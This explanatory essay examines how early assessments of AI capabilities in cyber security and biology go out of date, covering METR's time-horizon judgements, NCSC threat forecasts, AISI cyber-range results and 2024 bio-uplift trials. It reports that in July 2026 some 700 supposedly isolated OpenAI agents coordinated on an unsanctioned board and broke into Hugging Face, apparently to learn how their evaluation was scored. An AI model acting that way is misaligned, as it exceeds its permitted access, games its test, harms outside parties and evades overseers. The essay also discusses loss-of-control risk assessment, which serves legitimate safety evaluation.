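# Why early assessments of AI capabilities age badly, and how to word them

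## What a capability assessment claims, and how it can go out of date

A capability assessment is a published judgement of what an AI system can do, or how much risk it adds, in a field such as cyber security, biology, persuasion or programming. AI companies publish assessments alongside new models, and government institutes, universities and independent testing groups produce their own. Officials use them when deciding which safeguards to ask for. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date.

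An early assessment is the first published judgement of AI capabilities in a field, and several have aged badly. Researchers measured what one year's systems could do with that year's tools, and people then repeated the result as a fact about AI in general. Some of these judgements were wrong from the start and others were correct but misread, though they look alike in hindsight.

### What goes into an assessment

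The easiest part of a capability assessment to run is the benchmark, a standardised test whose scores allow comparison across models and over time. Automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The 2026 International AI Safety Report goes further, warning that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

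In red-team exercises, specialists probe the model as an adversary would, looking for dangerous abilities and ways around its safeguards. Human trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, that such trials are often randomised, much like drug trials.

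Every capability assessment relies on expert judgement, mostly in ways that are hard to see. Suppose biologists believe that novices can't do serious harm because they lack laboratory skill. A developer may then test whether a model can supply that skill, and conclude from a poor result that the risk is low. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. If the biologists picked the wrong bottleneck, the conclusion can be wrong even when the test is flawless. Some assessments rely entirely on expert judgement, such as *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in January 2024. The agency's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry and academic knowledge, and the published text reports no test of any particular model.

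Even a benchmark score needs interpreting. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability rather than a direct measurement, because using it as evidence presupposes a theory of what being capable at the task means. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing. A model that fails a task when it has to answer at once may pass when it has room to reason and try again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks testers to document the reasoning effort, the company that served the model and whether its safeguards were on. It also asks them to keep the questions they use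 for tuning prompts separate from those that produce the final score, because prompts tuned on the scored questions may not work as well on others.

Because test results depend on this effort, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a success proves the capability is there, while a failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to elicit it. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

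### One assessment, part by part

In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an assessment of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that is careful enough to examine in detail. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Part | In METR's assessment |
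|---|---|
| System tested | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Date | November 19, 2025 |
| Elicitation | METR's own agent software, with up to 32 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt |
| Task | 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security |
| Result | 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) |
| Class of systems | "on-trend agents developed by OpenAI" |
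| Period | The next six months |

METR concluded that the overall risk of an AI takeover from those agents in that period was very low.

METR could report the system, date, elicitation, task and result from its own work, but it had to infer the class and the period. Its researchers estimated how fast the time horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, projected that growth forward and took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. They judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what their two danger scenarios require: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run independently of humans. The projection assumes no sudden break in the trend. For its judgement, METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not independently verify, for instance that nobody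 had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.

Each part can go out of date separately, and it is easy to get the class of systems wrong. METR's conclusion was about OpenAI's agents, but another passage referred to "AI systems in the next 6 months", although the growth rates came from OpenAI's models alone. In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of measurements. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) gives that model's horizon as about 12 hours, which is more than four times the November figure and close to the worst case for OpenAI. The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime. In May, METR added another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.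 These measurements don't refute the conclusion about OpenAI's agents, but anyone who remembered it as a conclusion about AI agents in general could no longer rely on it by the spring.

The period ended in May 2026. METR published its next full evaluation report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on June 26, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The November judgement did not cover the weeks in between.

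Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, offers a general rule for such cases. If a later claim differs from the original result in the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded or the period, the step from the result to the claim needs evidence. An unchanged product name doesn't count as evidence, since the model behind it may have changed. Published checklists include many of the same details. McCaslin and colleagues call for the exact model version, the elicitation methods and predictions of near-term performance, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, include the tools and computing budget the system had.

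A small change in wording can turn a dated result for one model into a general claim about the present. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, gives the example of a test in which GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024. Rewording this as "Large language models achieve 68%" leaves the experiment as sound as before, but it drops the date and extends the claim to a changing group of systems, including models that nobody had built at the time. Iacono's audit of published papers, one of several, found that most included at least one model family with a successor already on the market.

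The error from relying on an old assessment can be large. Iacono cites company-reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, of 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though the two tests used different prompts and tools. Iacono expects claims about accuracy or rankings to go out of date fastest, and findings about people and institutions, such as how much students trust a chatbot, to last longer.

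### Four outcomes that look alike afterwards

Some assessments are wrong when made. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one type in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts after a project called Naptime gave it a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. The 5% figure was accurate for the original test set-up, but anyone who reported it as the limit of GPT-4 Turbo's ability was wrong on the day of publication, and adding a date to the claim would not have corrected it.

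A well-known finding about programmers was right when it was made, but people then read it as lasting, which a date would have helped prevent. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) took 246 tasks from 16 experienced developers and randomly decided whether each task allowed AI tools. METR (2026), where the researchers work, reports that developers were 20% slower with AI, based on data gathered between February and June 2025. A follow-up experiment gave an unreliable signal, largely because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. METR still thought it likely that AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than its earlier estimates showed, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were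 actually slower*). The original result still holds for those developers and those tools, but not as a lasting fact about AI and programming.

Forecasts can be wrong. In February 2026, before METR had published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, respondents to an informal Twitter poll guessed 7.9 hours on average. METR measured about 12 hours, which is about 50% more. The respondents also expected OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to lead, but by April Opus 4.6 was ahead. Time-horizon estimates have wide margins of error, so part of the miss may be noise.

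When a forecaster calls an event unlikely and it happens, it is harder to tell whether the forecaster made a mistake. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". If, hypothetically, one had appeared in November 2024, whether that counted against the agency would depend on what "unlikely" means, and British intelligence analysts have an official definition of the word.

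### What "unlikely" means

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) Probability Yardstick, which assigns a probability range to each of seven verbal terms.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
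| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express probability in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too exact. Defence Intelligence's *Communicating probability* (2023) explains that the scale of probability terms has gaps for a similar reason. Defence Intelligence, part of Britain's armed forces, developed the first version of the scale in the early 2000s. The problem of expressing odds in words is much older. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American analyst Sherman Kent looks back at a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent held that analysts had a duty to find language that would convey their exact judgement, although readers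 do not always understand the odds a writer intends.

On the yardstick, an "unlikely" event has about the same chance as rolling a five or a six on a die. If a forecaster calls five independent events unlikely and each has a 30% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, so a single occurrence is weak evidence against the forecaster. The probability that all five occur is 0.3⁵, or roughly one in 400, so that outcome would make the stated odds very doubtful. AI events may not be independent, because a single technical advance can cause several of them. Several "unlikely" events occurring together would then be weaker evidence against the forecaster than this calculation suggests.

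British analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, separately from the probability. The rating reflects how sound the basis for the judgement is, including how quickly the situation is changing. An analyst can therefore coherently describe an outcome in AI as "unlikely, with low confidence" to warn readers that the probability may soon change.

### A test for a single sentence

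All of these cases can be judged by whether a reader who relied on the sentence a year later would have been misled. "AI tools of early 2025 slowed 16 experienced developers by 20%" would not mislead them, because it identifies the tools, but "AI slows developers down" would. Giving 5% as the measure of what GPT-4 Turbo could do would mislead readers immediately. Whether a stated probability misleads depends on how the reader uses it. A reader who prepared for a one-in-three chance was not misled when the event happened, but one who took "unlikely" to mean "no" was. Giving the range alongside the word is most of what a writer can do to prevent that misreading.

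A sentence assessing AI capabilities has to be accurate in the form people repeat, which often omits the caveats. METR described the risk as "very low" for a named developer over a period of six months, and warned that trends can break. If someone had quoted only "very low" in November 2025, a person reading the quote in November 2026 could not have told that the judgement had expired in May 2026.

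## Cyber security: official judgements overtaken within their own time frame

Cyber security is a useful field for checking how long judgements about AI last, because official assessments of the threat can be compared with tests of the models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published assessments in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026, each covering a later period than the last. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its results show which of the NCSC's judgements held for the period they covered and which looked doubtful before it ended.

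### Three assessments in under three years

In January 2024 the NCSC estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years: highly capable states; other capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell hacking services to governments; and novices. The analysts rated the expected uplift for each group at five stages of an attack. They expected the largest gain for novices in social engineering, which is tricking people into giving away access, for example with a fake email. They expected the smallest gains in lateral movement, when an intruder spreads from one machine to the rest of a network, with minimal uplift for the two skilled groups and none for novices. The ratings are easy to misread because "moderate uplift" ranks below "uplift" on the agency's scale.

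The NCSC based its ratings on two expected bottlenecks. It expected that finding software flaws, writing malicious programs and moving through networks would still rely on human expertise in the near term. It also thought that attackers would need good training data to use AI effectively, which favoured states and established criminal groups. It therefore judged that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

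The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, gave more weight to software flaws. The agency now thought it highly likely that AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of these flaws would be the most significant development. It considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 and said that "skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." It also warned that "technical surprise is likely."

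On the official yardstick, these words mean a 25% to 35% chance of fully automated advanced attacks and a 55% to 75% chance of a technical surprise. The NCSC did not say which of its judgements a surprise would upset. It also did not give any of them a confidence rating, in 2024 or in 2025, although British analysts have a scale for such ratings.

The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. The agency published its annual review at about the same time, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the review's main judgements. In the table's November 2026 column, the period comes from the assessment and the other entries come from the review and its launch.

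| | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Two years, with some judgements only to 2025 | To 2027 | To 2028 |
| States | Highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations | Only highly capable states able to use AI's full potential in the near term | China and Russia "routinely" using AI by 2028 |
| Software flaws | Work still relies on human expertise; any limited uplift goes to skilled attackers | Highly likely the most significant area of AI development | AI already helps people find flaws on a scale once unimaginable |
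| Most serious use | Advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 |
| Defence | AI will offset some of the threat; extent unclear | Almost certain divide between systems that keep pace and those that do not | Defenders keep a structural advantage if they invest |

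The NCSC became more worried, but the bottom of the table doesn't show by how much, because the judgements concern different events. Two judgements from 2026 have the same problem. In June the agency thought it likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale across critical infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a page from the British defence think tank RUSI. In November it used "highly likely", which means 80–90%, compared with 55–75% for "likely". However, a single ransomware attack would be enough to fulfil the November judgement, while the June one requires exploitation at scale. The November event could therefore be more probable even if nothing had changed since June.

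One judgement hardly changed. In 2025 the NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, and in November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the danger did not come from AI inventing new ways to attack. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, likewise describes AI as increasing the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks while leaving attackers' goals largely unchanged.

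The agency was less careful in its publicity than in its analysis. The headline of a November press release, the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no qualification. The analysts' term, "highly likely", leaves a 10% to 20% chance that no such attack happens.

In December the agency went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by Peter Haigh. The NCSC now considers an organisation's cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, an article from the British security firm fromIT. The NCSC's own assessment dates from May 2025, and its forecast period was still running when the agency gave this warning.

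### What AISI's tests found

In May 2024, four months after the first NCSC assessment, AISI reported that leading models could solve simple hacking challenges but mostly failed at university-level ones. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from around a tenth in early 2024. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. So when the NCSC published its May 2025 assessment, models had only just begun to complete tasks at that level.

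These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a planned route of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulations.

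AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, and the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* and an accompanying technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*.

| | The Last Ones, April 2026 | Zero Energy, December 2026 |
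|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small and hardened |
| Way in | Planted by the designers | None planted |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection on machines; nobody monitoring or responding |
| Best result | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs |
| Other models | Claude Opus 4.6: no full solution, 16 steps on average | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
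| Resources | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra: median 15.4 hours and $168; GPT-6 Astra: median 42.6 hours and $429 |

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), a computing infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time and cost both fell by about 60% between the two versions.

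AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the network's research section and gave them no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The people who built the test had also underestimated the next models, even though they had the latest results.

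Zero Energy still differs from a real target in ways that matter. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports AISI's own list of limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public would not get the same results from them. No security team was watching the network. One Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The whole network was on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. AISI had also made a mistake in the set-up that gave the models a better starting position than intended. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range, so the mistake probably can't explain the result alone, but it may have made the successful runs faster and cheaper.

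The samples are also small. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the interval is narrower but still extends down to about 74%.

Scores on tests of complete attacks also tend to jump suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same, independent chance of completing each one. At 90% per step, it finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 99%, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real steps aren't independent and a model can often retry, but the arithmetic shows how a modest gain in reliability can take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average and never reached the end, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and reached the end three times. The NCSC's May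 2025 judgement concerned attacks automated from end to end, so a jump of this kind could make it out of date.

Other tests of the same models show a smaller change than Zero Energy's leap from no successes to nothing but successes. Irregular, a security company, runs a test called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

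| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did at least twice as well as its predecessor at every level except the top one, where neither model solved any challenges. It still fails most of the harder problems.

### How the judgements of 2024 and 2025 hold up

The January 2024 judgement about advanced uses covered the period before 2025, and AISI's results from May 2024 fit it. The uplift ratings covered the two years to January 2026. Mythos Preview crossed a whole network, but it came out in April 2026, more than two months after the ratings had expired, so it does not contradict the rating of "no uplift" in lateral movement. AISI also measured what models could do alone, whereas the NCSC was estimating how much AI would help people attack. Even in the Zero Energy tests, as Zorz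 notes, AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The reasoning in the 2024 assessment held up less well than its ratings. Its analysts expected advanced uses to stay with attackers who had good data and expertise of their own. But GPT-6.2 Astra is a general-purpose commercial model, and the median run against Zero Energy cost $168 in model usage. OpenAI had already done the expensive training, so whoever ran the model needed neither a collection of past exploits nor a team of AI specialists. The safeguards, which AISI had turned off, are now the main barrier between most attackers and this ability. The NCSC had asked for its assumption of no major AI breakthrough to be kept under review, and by 2026 its assumption about who would hold the data needed review too.

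In early 2024, after finding state-linked hackers among OpenAI's users, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited, incremental help beyond what they could get from tools without AI. Because the statement compares GPT-4 with the other tools of its day, later findings about newer models can't refute it. But the companies may have underestimated GPT-4 even at the time. The Naptime project later raised GPT-4 Turbo's score sharply by giving it better tools, so a skilled attacker could perhaps have got more help from GPT-4 than the hackers the companies caught did.

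Later evidence of misuse shows why the statement shouldn't be applied to AI in general. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used AI at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to the final damage, and 67.3% had used it for offensive tools such as malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These figures describe what people tried to do and don't measure how much AI helped them.

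The May 2025 judgement is harder to assess, partly because "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. In early December 2026 the judgement therefore had either less than a month or almost thirteen months to run. Its main sentence is also about attacks, so results from a test range, however hard the range, do not directly test it. Even one clear case of a fully automated advanced attack would be only weak evidence against a judgement of "unlikely".

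Two neighbouring sentences are harder to defend because they have no probability attached. The first is that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". The Zero Energy result is direct evidence against that need, at least for a small, undefended network. The second is that only highly capable states would be able to harness AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. A charitable reader can take both as explanations of the judgement marked "unlikely", which would leave room for exceptions. But anyone who quoted them without that judgement would have passed on an unqualified prediction, which the NCSC's own probability terms were meant to prevent.

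AISI worded its April 2026 finding more narrowly, and it has lasted better. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range built around industrial control systems. AISI declined to conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The December results did not undermine either statement.

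### The break-in at Hugging Face

The closest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored.

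The NCSC had called a fully automated, end-to-end advanced attack unlikely, and whether this was one depends on how one reads each part of that phrase. The automation seems clear enough, since people set up the evaluation but the agents organised the attack among themselves. The attack also ran from a test environment into a real company's systems, which is a reasonable meaning of "end-to-end".

The difficulty is the word "advanced", which the NCSC did not define, although its assessment has a glossary. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Those cases do not establish how sophisticated the Hugging Face attack was. Someone could also argue that coordinating hundreds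 of attackers is advanced in itself, whatever methods each attacker uses.

The NCSC was also writing about hostile states, criminals and hackers for hire who use AI as a tool. At Hugging Face no such person was involved, and the agents acted against the intentions of the company running them. An assessment organised by type of attacker has no obvious category for an attack that no human intended.

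On balance, the break-in partly matches the attacks the NCSC called unlikely, and it does not show that this judgement was wrong. It is stronger evidence against the claim that skilled people would have to stay involved, because the target was a real company. The Hugging Face staff who had to deal with the intrusion faced much the same problem whether or not a hostile state had ordered it.

### Whether the alarm over Mythos was justified

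Other evidence suggests that people made too much of Mythos Preview and of AI hacking in general. The model's best-known success was on a range with no defenders, where it succeeded in three of ten attempts. Its lead over other models also depended on the software around them, known as a harness or scaffold. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap.

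This result undermines the claim that Mythos was uniquely capable. It gives little reason to think the danger was exaggerated, since it means that Booz Allen's first round underrated the other models. GPT-5.5's success on an AISI range by May suggests the same thing. An organisation that had planned its defences around one restricted model would have prepared for too few attackers.

A more general doubt is whether any of this is new. A guest commentary for RUSI points out that people had similar fears in the 2000s, when easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit became widely available, and that the worst disruption from automation often comes before defenders adapt. This is a fair reason not to treat every new model as a complete break. But the comparison is weaker for the most recent models, because a person had to direct the older tools at each stage, while on Zero Energy the models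 needed only a goal.

The sceptics' best evidence is that no wave of attacks had arrived. In September 2026 Martin noted that software makers had been releasing security fixes at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of rapid change, but that attacks had not risen comparably. In November experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Defenders may be fixing flaws before attackers exploit them, safeguards may be keeping the best models away from criminals, or attackers may simply need time. AI-assisted attacks may also be hard to recognise. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and we can't tell from the number of attacks so far which are right.

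In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. Six weeks later the agency's annual review said defenders had the structural advantage, because they control the systems under attack and can change them. Both can be true if attackers gain first and defenders catch up, but neither statement gave a date for that change.

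Horne's warning in November could turn out to be exaggerated. According to Martin, he spoke of a "real prospect" that cyber incidents would rise as never before in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the official yardstick, and "the coming months" has no end date, so if the rise doesn't come, there will be no agreed date for judging the warning wrong.

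## Biology: when "no significant uplift" was read as "no risk"

In January 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and at OpenAI published trials testing whether AI chatbots could help people plan or prepare a biological attack. Neither group found a statistically significant effect. Both described the weaknesses of their work at length, but other people repeated shorter conclusions that were stronger than the evidence supported.

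### The trials of January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. The twelve main teams each had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. Four could use only the internet, while the other eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans for viability on a scale from 1 to 9.

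Teams with a chatbot scored slightly worse on average (3.30) than teams without one (3.52). The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan scored in the satisfactory range. The researchers concluded that "biological weapon attack planning lies beyond the existing capability frontier of LLMs" (large language models, the systems behind chatbots). They also wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", and that it was an open question how long the finding would last.

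OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the other trial, which had 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. Everyone answered five questions about different stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten for accuracy.

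Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that the uplift was too small to be conclusive.

OpenAI gave its experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, whereas RAND's teams used chatbots with their safeguards on. One of these chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. RAND's result therefore reflects the safeguards of 2023 as well as the models' knowledge.

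### How people quoted the results

In a newsletter about its preliminary findings, RAND wrote that chatbots could produce concerning outputs, but that it "remains to be seen" whether they added to the threat from information already online. The final wording was firmer, with RAND's researchers concluding that chatbots "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by groups or individuals outside government, according to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the trial covered only planning. The conclusion also didn't mention that the models dated from the summer of 2023.

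OpenAI described the same result in yet another way, as a finding that language models did not increase access to information. But RAND had scored whole plans, and a team that finds more information can still write a bad plan.

Even Walsh, who criticised both organisations for overstating their results, summed up the two trials as showing that a chatbot "did not give users an edge". In OpenAI's trial, however, people with GPT-4 scored higher on average. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance, which is not the same as finding no difference.

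Some of the caveats did reach the public. The news site DailyAI called it comforting that no team had produced a workable plan, but it also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might succeed where current ones had failed.

### What a null result can rule out

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. A study with low power will usually find no significant result whether or not the effect exists, so not finding one is weak evidence that there is no effect.

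Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 points, and that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the data were compatible with chatbots making plans anywhere from about a third worse to almost a quarter better. The one-point figure also overstates the trial's sensitivity. One point is about the smallest measured difference that would have been statistically significant, so a trial of this size would miss a true one-point improvement about half the time.

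Much of the noise came from differences between teams. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team whose members were skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards, but the team owed its score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Its scoring process was also less demanding than the other teams'. With only twelve main teams, one unusually diligent group could hide or mimic the effect of a chatbot.

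OpenAI had about 25 people in each arm of its trial and acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also used the Bonferroni correction, which makes significance harder to reach by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The correction is meant to limit false positives, which become more likely as more tests are run. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, without the correction.

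Walsh reports that critics objected to the correction. The correction is reasonable for a researcher who wants to avoid reporting effects that don't exist. But OpenAI was trying to build an early warning system, and its own researchers pointed out that for such a system, missing a danger may be much worse than raising a false alarm. A reader who saw only "not statistically significant" could not have known that the result depended on the correction.

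The same problem is easiest to see when nobody succeeds at all. Suppose ten people attempt a task and all ten fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Zero successes in ten attempts is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. After 100 failures in a row, the upper bound is still about 3%, which is high if each success could cause an epidemic. The bound also applies only to the people, models and conditions in the test, so it doesn't cover next year's model.

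### What changed in 2025

The strongest new evidence about models' knowledge came from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions, which often include images, are about practical problems in virology experiments, and SecureBio intended the answers to be impossible to find online. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

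The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. Most expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched one by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level.

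When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its safeguards to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. The company called this precautionary and provisional because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg agreed with the decision, although they found no strong evidence that existing models could enable amateurs to develop them.

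In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected some successors of o3 to reach the high-risk level in the company's classification (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes measures such as training models to handle sensitive biological requests safely and monitoring for misuse. The company considered it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

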